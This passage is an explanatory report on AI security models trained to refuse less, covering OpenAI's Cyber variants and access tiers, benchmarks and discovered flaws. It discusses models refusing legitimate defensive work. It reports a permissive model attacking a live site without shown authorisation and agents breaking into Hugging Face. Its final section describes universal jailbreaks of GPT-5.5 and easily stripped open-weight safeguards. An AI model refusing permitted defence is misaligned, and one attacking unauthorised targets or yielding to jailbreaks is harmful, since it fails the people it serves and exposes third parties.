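# The safety tradeoffs of releasing AI security models that refuse less

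## What is a security model that refuses less, and how does it differ from the ordinary one?

A permissive variant is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to refuse fewer requests in one field, so far mostly computer security. Companies such as OpenAI train their general models to refuse many requests related to breaking into computers. Security professionals do this for a living, with the owner's permission, and by the summer of 2026 the leading models were refusing many of them at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). To address this, OpenAI offers a line of separate security models to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. The line began with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and reached GPT-6 Cyber in November. Google and Anthropic run programmes with the same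 aim but a somewhat different design.

A model that will help a bank's security team test the bank's servers by attacking them will give the same help to anyone else who gains access to it. How serious that is depends mainly on which restriction the company lifted and whether the model also got better at hacking, details that are usually not clear from the product's name.

### One request, two kinds of sender

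When a software maker publishes a flaw and its fix, both defenders and attackers may want an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Running the exploit is the surest way for a defender to find out whether the company's own set-up exposes the flaw, and the defender will want to run it again after installing the fix to check that it fails. An attacker wants the same code for use on machines whose owners have not installed the fix yet. The defender's request for the code and the attacker's can be identical word for word.

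Zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, raise the same difficulty one step earlier. The search for them is the same whether the finder means to report the flaw or use it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could start a responsible repair or a break-in. The model usually cannot check whether the code belongs to the user. Work of this kind is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. Shao (2026) writes in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that, as a result, restrictions on general models that stop attackers also block legitimate security work.

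A developer can put such restrictions in two main places, one of which is the model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests until it does so habitually. This habit is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so every copy of the weights includes it. OpenAI began this kind of training for security with GPT-5.2 and extended it over the next releases, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

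Requests can also be blocked outside the model by a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block them regardless of what the model would have said. It runs alongside the model on the company's servers, and the company can adjust it or exempt a particular customer without changing the model's weights. In February, OpenAI described model training and automated monitoring as separate layers. Training was meant to handle clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, while the monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might flag developers doing legitimate security work while the company calibrated it.

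Both layers work only from the text of the conversation, so they can't determine intent when a defender and an attacker send the same text. They can only be strict with both or lenient with both. Trusted access tries to address this by adding outside information about who the customer is.

### Three different ways to loosen a model

News reports often describe security models that refuse less as having "fewer guardrails". That phrase covers at least three changes, which have different effects and risks.

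A company can relax or switch off the classifiers for approved accounts. Those customers use the same model as everyone else, with less screening, and the company can reverse the change for a single account immediately. The model itself still refuses whatever it has learned to refuse.

A company can also train the model itself to refuse less. This produces a new set of weights, in effect a second model that is willing to help by default. No setting restores the original refusals, so the company can only control who has access to the new model. In the strict sense, a permissive variant is a model trained this way.

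Finally, a company can train the model to be better at security work by having it practice finding flaws or writing exploits. This also changes the weights, but skill is separate from willingness, so a model can be expert and still refuse nearly every request, or accept requests and do the work badly.

People confuse a model's skill with its willingness to attempt a task because most published scores combine the two. A model that declines a task gets a zero, just as if it had tried and failed, so a permissive variant may score higher because it has new skills or only because it refuses less. The only clean comparison is with the ordinary model after the company has lifted its restrictions, and even that works only if the ordinary model then attempts the task.

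### Where each product falls

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, piloted in February 2026, is in its basic form an example of the first kind of loosening. By May, approved users got what OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) calls "lower classifier-based refusals" on the general model GPT-5.5. They could use it for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix holds, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The models with "Cyber" in their names are also retrained.

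| Version | Released in 2026 | Built on | Trained to refuse less | Trained for more skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes, including the analysis of compiled programs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Very little |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | June | GPT-5.5 | Yes, further | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, further | Yes |
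| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes, and to stay within authorised scope |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber both to refuse less and to do more. It called the model "cyber-permissive" and said that it lowered the refusal boundary for legitimate work, but had also tuned it for new abilities, such as examining compiled software for malware and weaknesses without the source code. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closest to a model that only refuses less. OpenAI said it had trained the preview primarily to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The company described the June update as "more permissive and more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, and every release since has increased both permissiveness and capability. GPT-6 Cyber was also trained to keep to the authorised scope,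 meaning the systems and actions that a user has permission to test.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with relaxed security screening, and the company recommends that most of them start there. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security, for work like penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems) and red teaming (a fuller rehearsal of an attack). On OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*, the Red label pointed to a separate model, gpt-5.6-cyber, whereas Blue is a way of running a model that the public also uses.

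The line between the tiers is less clear in the GPT-6 generation. In *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a Korean developer's comparison of the launch announcement with the technical documents, Park (2026) notes that customers needed Red approval to get GPT-6 Astra with relaxed refusals, although that setting carries the Blue name. Ordinary Blue customers got Astra with its standard safeguards. OpenAI was also widening an early test of Astra through Blue, so this arrangement may soon change. GPT-6 Cyber, at the top, required further approval even for Red customers. It cost $20 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of Astra.

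Google's Fairwind programme resembles Blue more than Red. Shao describes it as offering vetted defenders Google's leading general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without its cyber guardrails, and does not mention a separately trained security model. In April 2026, a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview and supplied it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview was a general model that Anthropic held back from the public because of what it could do, rather than a version of a public model trained to refuse less. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presents the OpenAI release as a response to Mythos Preview. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three access tiers in October, which brings its system closer to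 OpenAI's.

### A worked example

In May, OpenAI published a demonstration that illustrates the levels with two linked requests about a real flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw was made public in December 2025.

The opening request asks for a demonstration exploit for the flaw, with documentation. OpenAI published two possible responses from ordinary GPT-5.5. In one, the user sees a notice that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk and that security workers can apply for trusted access. In the other, the model itself declines to write the exploit and offers harmless substitutes, such as a scanner that checks whether a vulnerable version is installed. The notice appears to come from the classifier, and the model's reply from its refusal training. For a user with trusted access, the same GPT-5.5 builds a deliberately vulnerable practice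 server, writes the exploit, runs it against that server and documents the fixes.

In the follow-up request, the user asks the model to try the exploit on a live site at a given address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but offers to help the user work out which of their own systems may be exposed and to draft a way to check them without an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies, and reports that it broke into a test service and read basic information about the machine.

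The second request contains no evidence that the user has permission to test the site. It includes no contract or mention of ownership, and an intruder could have typed the same line. Both models have the same information about the target, but one complies because of the account the request came from. Under this approach, called trusted access, the provider judges purpose when it vets customers rather than during the conversation, so preventing misuse depends on the vetting.

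OpenAI repeated the exercise in August, putting each of a series of requests to four set-ups. One request was for a tool that gets past a Mac's protection for stored secrets and reads the login data saved by a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol declined, both with its full safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, itself a permissive variant. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Authorised attack exercises do use such tools, but the request is close to stealing credentials, which OpenAI had given six months earlier as its example of something clearly malicious. The range of requests that OpenAI's models would help with had grown considerably in that time, at least for customers in the top tier.

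### What the completion rates measure

Single examples can mislead, and OpenAI also built a test to put a number on the difference. It counts how often a model responds to requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together, getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. OpenAI reported these results in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
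| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Relaxing the screening around Sol raised the share of requests it completed by half a percentage point, and retraining raised it by another 93 points. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model trained to refuse less, also completed far more requests than a newer model that only had its screening relaxed. For requests like these, almost all refusals come from the model's training rather than the screening, so a customer who gets Blue access will hardly notice any change.

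A request gets through only if the model is willing to answer it and the classifiers allow it. Under Blue, where OpenAI says it removes the system-level guardrails, Sol answered 2.0% of requests, so that is roughly the share the model is willing to answer. With the classifiers on, 1.5% got through. The classifiers therefore stopped about a quarter of the requests the model would have answered (0.5 out of 2.0), though percentages this small make that estimate shaky. The model itself declined the other 98%, so those requests don't show how well the classifiers would restrain a model that is willing to answer, which matters to anyone who hopes to use them to supervise a permissive variant.

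The results also depend on which requests the test includes. OpenAI designed it to measure how much less its new product refuses, and filled it with the advanced work for which it had created the Red tier. Routine defensive work doesn't always need that tier. In the React demonstration, trusted access alone was enough to turn a refusal into a working exploit on a practice server. The test also counts responses regardless of quality, so a 95% completion rate means that the model rarely refuses but doesn't show whether its exploits work.

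### How much more skilled are the variants?

OpenAI claimed no real gain in skill for the May preview, but the June version scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all three tests in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. On CyberGym, where an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws, the June version scored 85.6%, Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On SEC-bench Pro, the June version scored 69.8% to GPT-5.5's 63.1%. The gap was widest on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The June version scored 39.5% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Refusals may explain some of that gap, because ordinary models are most likely to refuse requests to write exploits.

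GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than its base model, Sol, on some tests and worse on others. OpenAI found it better on ExploitGym, at finding new flaws in open-source code, and at judging how severe they were. Sol did better on a test of discovering flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test that leaves more of the target's defences switched on. That was with the standard limit of 300 turns per agent, and the gap narrowed at 600. A customer who moved from Blue to Red in August got a model that was far less likely to refuse but slightly worse at some tasks.

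GPT-6 Cyber looks like a big jump at first sight, with 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. (The June score of 39.5% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber does not belong in this series. OpenAI rebuilt the test over the summer, and on the rebuilt version GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber.) But GPT-6 Astra, the general model underneath, scored 42.4% with its refusals relaxed. Of the 16.4 points between the two Cyber models, then, about 10 came with the new base model and 6 from the security training on top. Park collected the figures for the whole generation, and a selection makes the separate effects visible:

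| Test | Task | Astra, default | Astra, relaxed | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an exploit | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitGym, hardened | The same, with more defences on | – | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit recent browser flaws | 0.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without source code | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
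| SRE-Bench | Analyse compiled programs | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser script engines | – | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Attack known flaws in server software over a network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | – | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

Comparing the default column with the relaxed one shows the effect of lifting restrictions on a general model, which is very large on most of these tests. Astra goes from zero to 42.4% on ExploitGym, whereas relaxing Sol's safeguards barely changed the August completion rates. If the relaxed setting leaves Astra's weights unchanged, as Blue does for Sol, then it was mostly a layer outside the model that stopped Astra from writing exploits in its default state. Which layer has the most effect therefore depends on the task and perhaps on the model, so it would be wrong to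 claim in general that training matters and classifiers don't.

Comparing relaxed Astra with GPT-6 Cyber isolates the effect of the retraining, which is small except on RemoteExploitBench. The other gains range from 1.6 points on SEC-Bench Pro to 8.3 on the web test, while Astra scored slightly higher on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks that the security lab Irregular ran. Riley reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI did not label the access mode for the comparison scores on the hardened test, SEC-Bench Pro and FrontierCyber. Park assigned them to the table's relaxed column because other scores from the same document match that setting.

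RemoteExploitBench is the exception, and it best illustrates what a permissive variant is for. OpenAI installed ordinary server applications with known flaws in a controlled environment and had the models attack them from outside. Astra declined every task, even with its refusals relaxed. GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% and failed one task, which implies that the test has only nineteen. The gap between 0% and 94.7% is almost no evidence about skill, because Astra may well be able to do all nineteen tasks, but nobody can get it to try without retraining it.

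Independent testing supports the view that the skill was already in the general model. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both general models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is a large advance between two general models released within two months of each other, and it did not involve a security variant.

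### High and Critical

OpenAI also gives its models a risk rating under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for deciding what precautions a release needs. The two levels that matter for cybersecurity are High and Critical. A model counts as High if it removes obstacles that have kept attacks from scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Critical, the top level, as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in multiple well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

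GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for the High level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and Sol is also rated High in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before its launch and rated it High too, since the extra training had improved some specialised skills but not enough to reach the Critical level. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in testing over the summer, and OpenAI delayed its release until September while it strengthened the safeguards, partly by training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. GPT-6 Cyber inherited the Critical rating. Riley notes, however, that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

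These ratings measure what a model can do, regardless of how often it refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, though Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced requests and Cyber completed 95.0%. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean tighter access. Astra, rated Critical, is on general release with safeguards, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated one level lower, is open only to approved customers. In April, OpenAI argued that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its then-current models, but that models it had deliberately made more permissive needed tighter controls on deployment. On that view, refusals are one of the safeguards, and when the company trains them away, it has to control access instead.

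## What do defenders gain from it?

In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to work out what a swarm of AI agents had done after breaking into its systems. The log of the agents' actions had more than 17,000 entries. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

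The team used GLM-5.2 to rebuild the timeline of the intrusion, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Others have since made stronger claims about the case than Hugging Face did. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, writes that switching models delayed the response. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face did not say that the blocks delayed containment. Its own AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, and the providers blocked the later work of reconstructing events. Changing models must have taken some time, but nobody has said how much. The company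 also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter when he told Forlini that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

The team may not have needed a permissive variant. OpenAI now assigns incident response and malware analysis to Daybreak Blue, the tier that relaxes the screening around a general model, and its trusted access programme was already running in July. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied to that programme or a similar one. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Using a model on OpenAI's servers would have meant sending that data outside.

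Defenders also need access before an emergency starts. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, argues on the website of SANS, a security training institute, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," and recommends trying out an open-weight model in advance. He also describes a limit to what any model could have done with this log. The agents were taking a test and had scattered code from it across the systems, and the responders could not distinguish that code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies.

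### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how common such refusals are. They took 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, and examined the answers of three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rate varied even more by task:

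| Task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All prompts | 12.2% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request looked bad, which would produce the same pattern, so Campbell and colleagues had the prompts rewritten without the claim of permission. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. If so, honest defenders can't fix the problem by explaining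 their situation, and someone outside the conversation has to vouch for them, which is a good argument for trusted access, whichever model is used.

The percentages are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searches for typical phrases and also counts vague or evasive answers. In a sample of 200 answers, the program labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Some of the prompts were also less plainly defensive than the paper implies. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition try-out, and it is easy to see why a model would decline. It is also not known how much the refusals hindered the students. Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they report no result.

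Because its models are older, the study may instead understate how often current models refuse defenders. None of the three refused any log analysis, the task on which Hugging Face got stuck two years later. OpenAI only began training its models to refuse security requests with GPT-5.2, so safeguards have tightened since the study's models came out. A log full of live attack code is also much more likely to trigger a refusal than a student's question about how to search a log.

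Bianco calls this friction the "safety penalty". It arises when guardrails meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand. He cites the Hugging Face case and the study by Campbell and colleagues as evidence, so his article adds a practitioner's judgement but no new data. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and such records, if published, would be far more useful than the 2024 figures.

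Even customers with special access have complained about refusals. OpenAI said in August that security researchers had encountered them persistently with GPT-5.5-Cyber, itself a permissive variant. When OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, it quoted an early tester, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps. He said the model had needed less than a day for problems that had defeated earlier models over several weeks of on-and-off attempts, and that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI selected this testimonial, and Atkinson credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals.

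### What the variants have found

The more concrete evidence of a benefit is the list of flaws that OpenAI's researchers have used these models to find in widely used software. Experts have scrutinized most of this software for years.

| Model | Software | Reported finding | Reported follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Two unknown flaws that work in combination | Google issued a fix |
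| GPT-5.6-Cyber | An unnamed operating system kernel | Over 400 flaws | Disclosure under way in August |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | An unnamed database | Three critical flaws | Disclosure under way in August |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | An unnamed mobile operating system | At least five flaws | Disclosure under way in August |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Firefox | 81 unknown flaws of high severity | Mozilla has fixed many |
| GPT-6 Cyber | The Linux kernel | Working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them unknown | OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to developers |

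The V8 result consists of only two flaws, but it is well documented. One flaw lets a malicious page read and overwrite memory it should not touch, but only inside a sealed-off area. The other lets the page escape that area. Google gave the first flaw a public identifier, CVE-2026-15903, which is outside confirmation that it was real.

Mozilla's fixes, which Riley reports, provide similar confirmation for Firefox. In an earlier project, Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity Firefox flaws. That was equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities*. This implies a 2025 total of a little over 70, so GPT-6 Cyber's 81 are about a year's worth.

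The Linux figures need more careful interpretation. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program and user may do. As Shao explains, the exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. They don't give an outsider access over the internet, but they would be very useful to one who had got in some other way. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which roughly matches the 360 that OpenAI did not count as previously unknown.

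The work was cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million in model usage, or a little under $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. That includes a working exploit and a proposed patch for each flaw, but not the time people need to review them.

### Why maintainers want the exploit

A critic might ask why defenders need exploits, since their aim is to fix the flaw. GPT-6 Astra, the general model, will review code and write patches for any customer but won't produce a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If defenders needed only a description of the flaw and a patch, the general model would be enough.

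The people who maintain a large program often receive more bug reports than they can deal with and have to decide which to handle first. A typical report shows that some unusual input crashes the program. The crash may be only a nuisance, or it may come from a memory error that an attacker could use to take over the machine, and it can take an expert days to tell which. A working exploit proves that an attacker could use the flaw. In the Linux project, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built exploits for 948 of them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Developers can reasonably start with those 948. The other 776 are not necessarily safe, since a better attacker might succeed where the model failed.

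Defenders can also use exploits to correct severity ratings. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped re-rate 30 known Firefox flaws that turned out to be more serious than people had thought. A flaw that is rated too low can go unfixed for a long time.

The maintainer can also test a fix by running the exploit against the patched version. OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers repeatable tests of this sort along with its proposed fixes. Without an exploit, the maintainer can't be sure that the patch blocks the attack it was written for. Someone still has to understand the cause, because a patch can stop that particular exploit and leave the underlying mistake in place.

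### Finding can outrun fixing

Reporting a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. A single run of a model can now find hundreds of flaws, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each report and take responsibility for each change, which limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Fixes to widely used software also take time to write, test and release.

OpenAI's own projects show that repairs lag behind discovery. When it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it was still working with developers to disclose and repair the hundreds of kernel, database and mobile flaws the model had found. Mozilla had fixed many, but not all, of the 81 Firefox flaws by early November.

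OpenAI has recognised the problem. When it released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, its *Daybreak* (2026) described the aim as moving beyond finding flaws to automating patches. The Linux project produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and OpenAI says kernel maintainers are moving quickly. By early November, though, OpenAI had sent them 304 critical findings. It's unclear what happened to the others. Developers already knew about some of them, and OpenAI may be holding back the rest to avoid overwhelming reviewers.

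Fewer refusals do little to ease this bottleneck directly. Ordinary Astra already writes patches, so a shortage of patches is no reason to release a model that refuses less. The variants supplement a patch with an exploit that shows the flaw is serious and a test that shows the repair holds, which should let a maintainer process each report faster. Whether this saves enough time to offset the extra reports is an empirical question, best measured by how many fixes reach users each month rather than how many flaws are found.

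### Skill or willingness?

General models were finding serious flaws without a special security version. Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity Firefox flaws and eight lesser ones in two weeks, although it was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. General models have since become good at exploitation too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra on a set of tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders might therefore have made much of this year's gains even if OpenAI had never trained a model to refuse less, because models in general have improved.

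The Linux project is OpenAI's most impressive result, but it can't show how much defenders gain from lower refusals alone. OpenAI's researchers got 166 working exploits with Sol in July and 948 in November. InternetUA reports that they used the same research set-up both times, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But between the two runs OpenAI changed the underlying general model, added specialised security training and lowered the refusals, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed. The comparison lacks a run of Astra, with its refusals relaxed, on the same kernel code. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits, relaxed Astra scored only about six points below GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%. If Linux followed that pattern, relaxed Astra would have produced most of the 948 exploits. This is a guess, because a benchmark of known flaws is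 a poor guide to a search for new ones.

A proper comparison would use three models built from the same base: the general model with its screening relaxed, a copy trained only to refuse less, and the full security variant. Each would get the same frozen copy of a large program, with the same tools and budget, and the researchers would record refusals separately from failed attempts. Comparing the first two models would show how much the extra willingness helps, and comparing the second and third would show how much the extra skill helps. OpenAI nearly had the second model in May, with the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Running that preview and GPT-5.5 on the same code would have answered much of the question.

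Even if general skill explained nearly everything, defenders would still need some loosening of the safeguards. Astra scores zero on ExploitGym with its default safeguards, so defenders can't use its skill at writing exploits until OpenAI relaxes them. The objection does cast doubt on how far the loosening has to go. A general model with relaxed screening may give approved defenders most of the benefit for reading malware, reconstructing an intrusion or confirming that a flaw is serious. The case for a retrained variant is strongest for work that the general model declines even with relaxed screening, such as attacking a running server over a network to test its defences.

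## Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere?

A criminal who gained access to a permissive variant could use it for attacks that ordinary models refuse to carry out. The marginal risk of releasing the variant is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a free model would have worked equally well for an attack, the variant added no harm. Marginal risk could therefore be low even if criminals used the variant in a hundred break-ins, provided nearly all of those break-ins would have happened anyway.

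An attacker without access to a lower-refusal variant has two main substitutes. One is a jailbroken ordinary model, which is about as skilled as the variant but runs on an account that the provider can monitor and close. The other is an open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse. Nobody can monitor its use or take it back, though it is less skilled than the variant.

### Jailbreaking an ordinary model

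Most of the variants' skill comes from the general model they are built on, so an attacker who could reliably jailbreak that model would have little need for a variant. The most useful jailbreak is a universal one, which works across a class of requests, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious security request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. It is unclear whether the updates worked, because a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking the final set-up. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, says that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in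 every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it.

Six hours is little time for a criminal group to spend, though the people who spent it here were specialists. Only one person has to find a jailbreak before others can copy it. But it may stop working once the provider learns of it, and anyone using it risks losing their account in the middle of an operation.

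Newer models appear harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this on two kinds of test, which it ran with its classifiers off to measure the model's training alone. In one, Astra faced a fixed set of hostile prompts written by other models, half of them by an attacker model not used in its training. In the other, the attacker adapted its approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

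Requiring the model to withstand every attempt makes sense because real attackers can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 99.9% resistance, the chance is still about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistent attackers can still get past a model that resists most attempts, so a provider also needs to notice the failed ones. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can be made to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk.

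AISI has seen a similar trend. For certain categories of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. These results don't show that a determined specialist would fail to jailbreak Astra, because OpenAI's tests used automated attackers, and a person looking for an entirely new approach may be harder to stop.

Stronger safeguards on OpenAI's general models can also increase the marginal risk of its permissive variants, even if the variants don't change. The harder it is to jailbreak Astra, the more an attacker gains from access to GPT-6 Cyber.

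### How good are the open-weight models?

An attacker using an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. These models often have little refusal training to reverse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

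GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 to succeed the model Hugging Face had used, has safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits what other testers have seen.

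The main limit on this substitute is therefore the models' skill. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, on which it only matched a model from November 2025. The newest estimate, from Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has started to widen again.

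A gap in months can also hide large differences on particular tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading American models. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Decoder gives the exact scores for the first row:

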